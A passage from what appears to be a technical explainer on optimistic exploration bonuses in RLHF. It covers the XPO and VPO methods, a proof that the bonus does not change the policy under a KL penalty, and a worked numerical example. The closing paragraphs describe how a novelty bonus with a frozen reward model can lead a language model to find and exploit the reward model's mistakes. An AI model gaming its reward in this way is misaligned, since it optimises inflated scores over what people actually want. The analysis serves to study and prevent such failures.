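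A UCB-style bonus would require estimating the uncertainty for each response, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model. Methods such as XPO (Xie and colleagues, 2024) and VPO (Cen and colleagues, 2025) instead build optimism into the training loss. Li and colleagues describe VPO as training the reward model both to fit the human comparisons and to maximize the best achievable value of the objective above. Among reward functions that fit the data about equally well, this training objective should therefore favor an optimistic one. A known formula links each reward function to its best policy, so the same loss can train the policy directly.

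### A bonus that changes nothing

Li and colleagues proved that, with a KL penalty, this second requirement has no effect on the policy. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective's highest value is β ln Z, which is the quantity the bonus tries to increase. Solving the formula for the reward gives

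r(y) = β ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

The reward of each response is thus the sum of a part that depends on the policy and a constant, β ln Z, that is the same for all responses to the prompt. Human comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so the constant cancels and the comparisons determine only the policy. Since the bonus depends only on the constant, raising all rewards equally can satisfy it, and the set of best policies is the same with and without the bonus.

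For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 1 and 2, and β is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23, and the objective's value is 1.16. Adding 5 to both rewards raises the value to 6.16 but doesn't change the predicted human preference or the policy.

The proof assumes that the overall level of the rewards can shift freely. If a method fixes that level, for instance by requiring some policy's average reward to be zero, the constant can't rise on its own and the bonus can affect the policy again. The result therefore holds for the common formula, but not necessarily for every algorithm derived from it.

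Li and colleagues show that when some other penalties replace KL, the same bonus does have an effect, but it wrongly favours responses that the reference model already writes often. Their alternative, the general exploratory bonus, uses the reference model's probabilities in the reward to push harder towards low-probability responses. In their experiments it generally did better than training without a bonus, and the best version also beat several earlier optimistic methods.

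A response can be rare without its reward being uncertain. A capable model seldom writes gibberish, for example, but we don't need more comparisons to know that people dislike it. Li and colleagues use rarity because it is easy to compute, and the KL penalty limits how far the model can move towards very unlikely text. But a bonus based on rarity doesn't provide the upper confidence bound that UCBVI's guarantees depend on.

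### Errors in the reward model

A learned reward model makes mistakes, and these enter the bound in the same way as the skills that a maths checker misses. Now E(π) is the average amount by which the reward model overrates the responses of policy π. With a KL penalty, the bound becomes

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [B(π̂) − B(π*)] + [E(π̂) − E(π*)] + β[K(π*) − K(π̂)]

where K(π) is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The last bracket is the price of the penalty, which can hold the model back from a better policy that is further away.

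The bonus and the reward model's error can together cause harm that neither would cause alone. Suppose response A has a true value of 0.70, which the reward model estimates correctly, and earns no bonus. Response B has a true value of 0.40, but the reward model gives it 0.65, and it earns a bonus of 0.10. Training favours B, with a total of 0.75, and loses 0.30 in true value. B would have lost to A without the bonus, scoring 0.65, or with an accurate reward model, scoring 0.50.

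This combination is likely because a novelty bonus leads the model towards responses unlike those people have compared, and the reward model has the least data on such responses. Yang and colleagues note that a single reward model may be unreliable and describe combining the votes of several. This reduces errors that differ between the models but not errors they all share.

Exploration helps only if people keep comparing responses during training. Suppose the reward model overrates response B. In online training, the bonus leads the language model to produce B, human judges prefer response A, and the next reward model, trained on their comparison, corrects the score. If the reward model is frozen, B gets the same inflated score every time. Exploration then produces no new information about what people want, and the bonus only makes it easier for the language model to find and exploit the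 reward model's mistakes.
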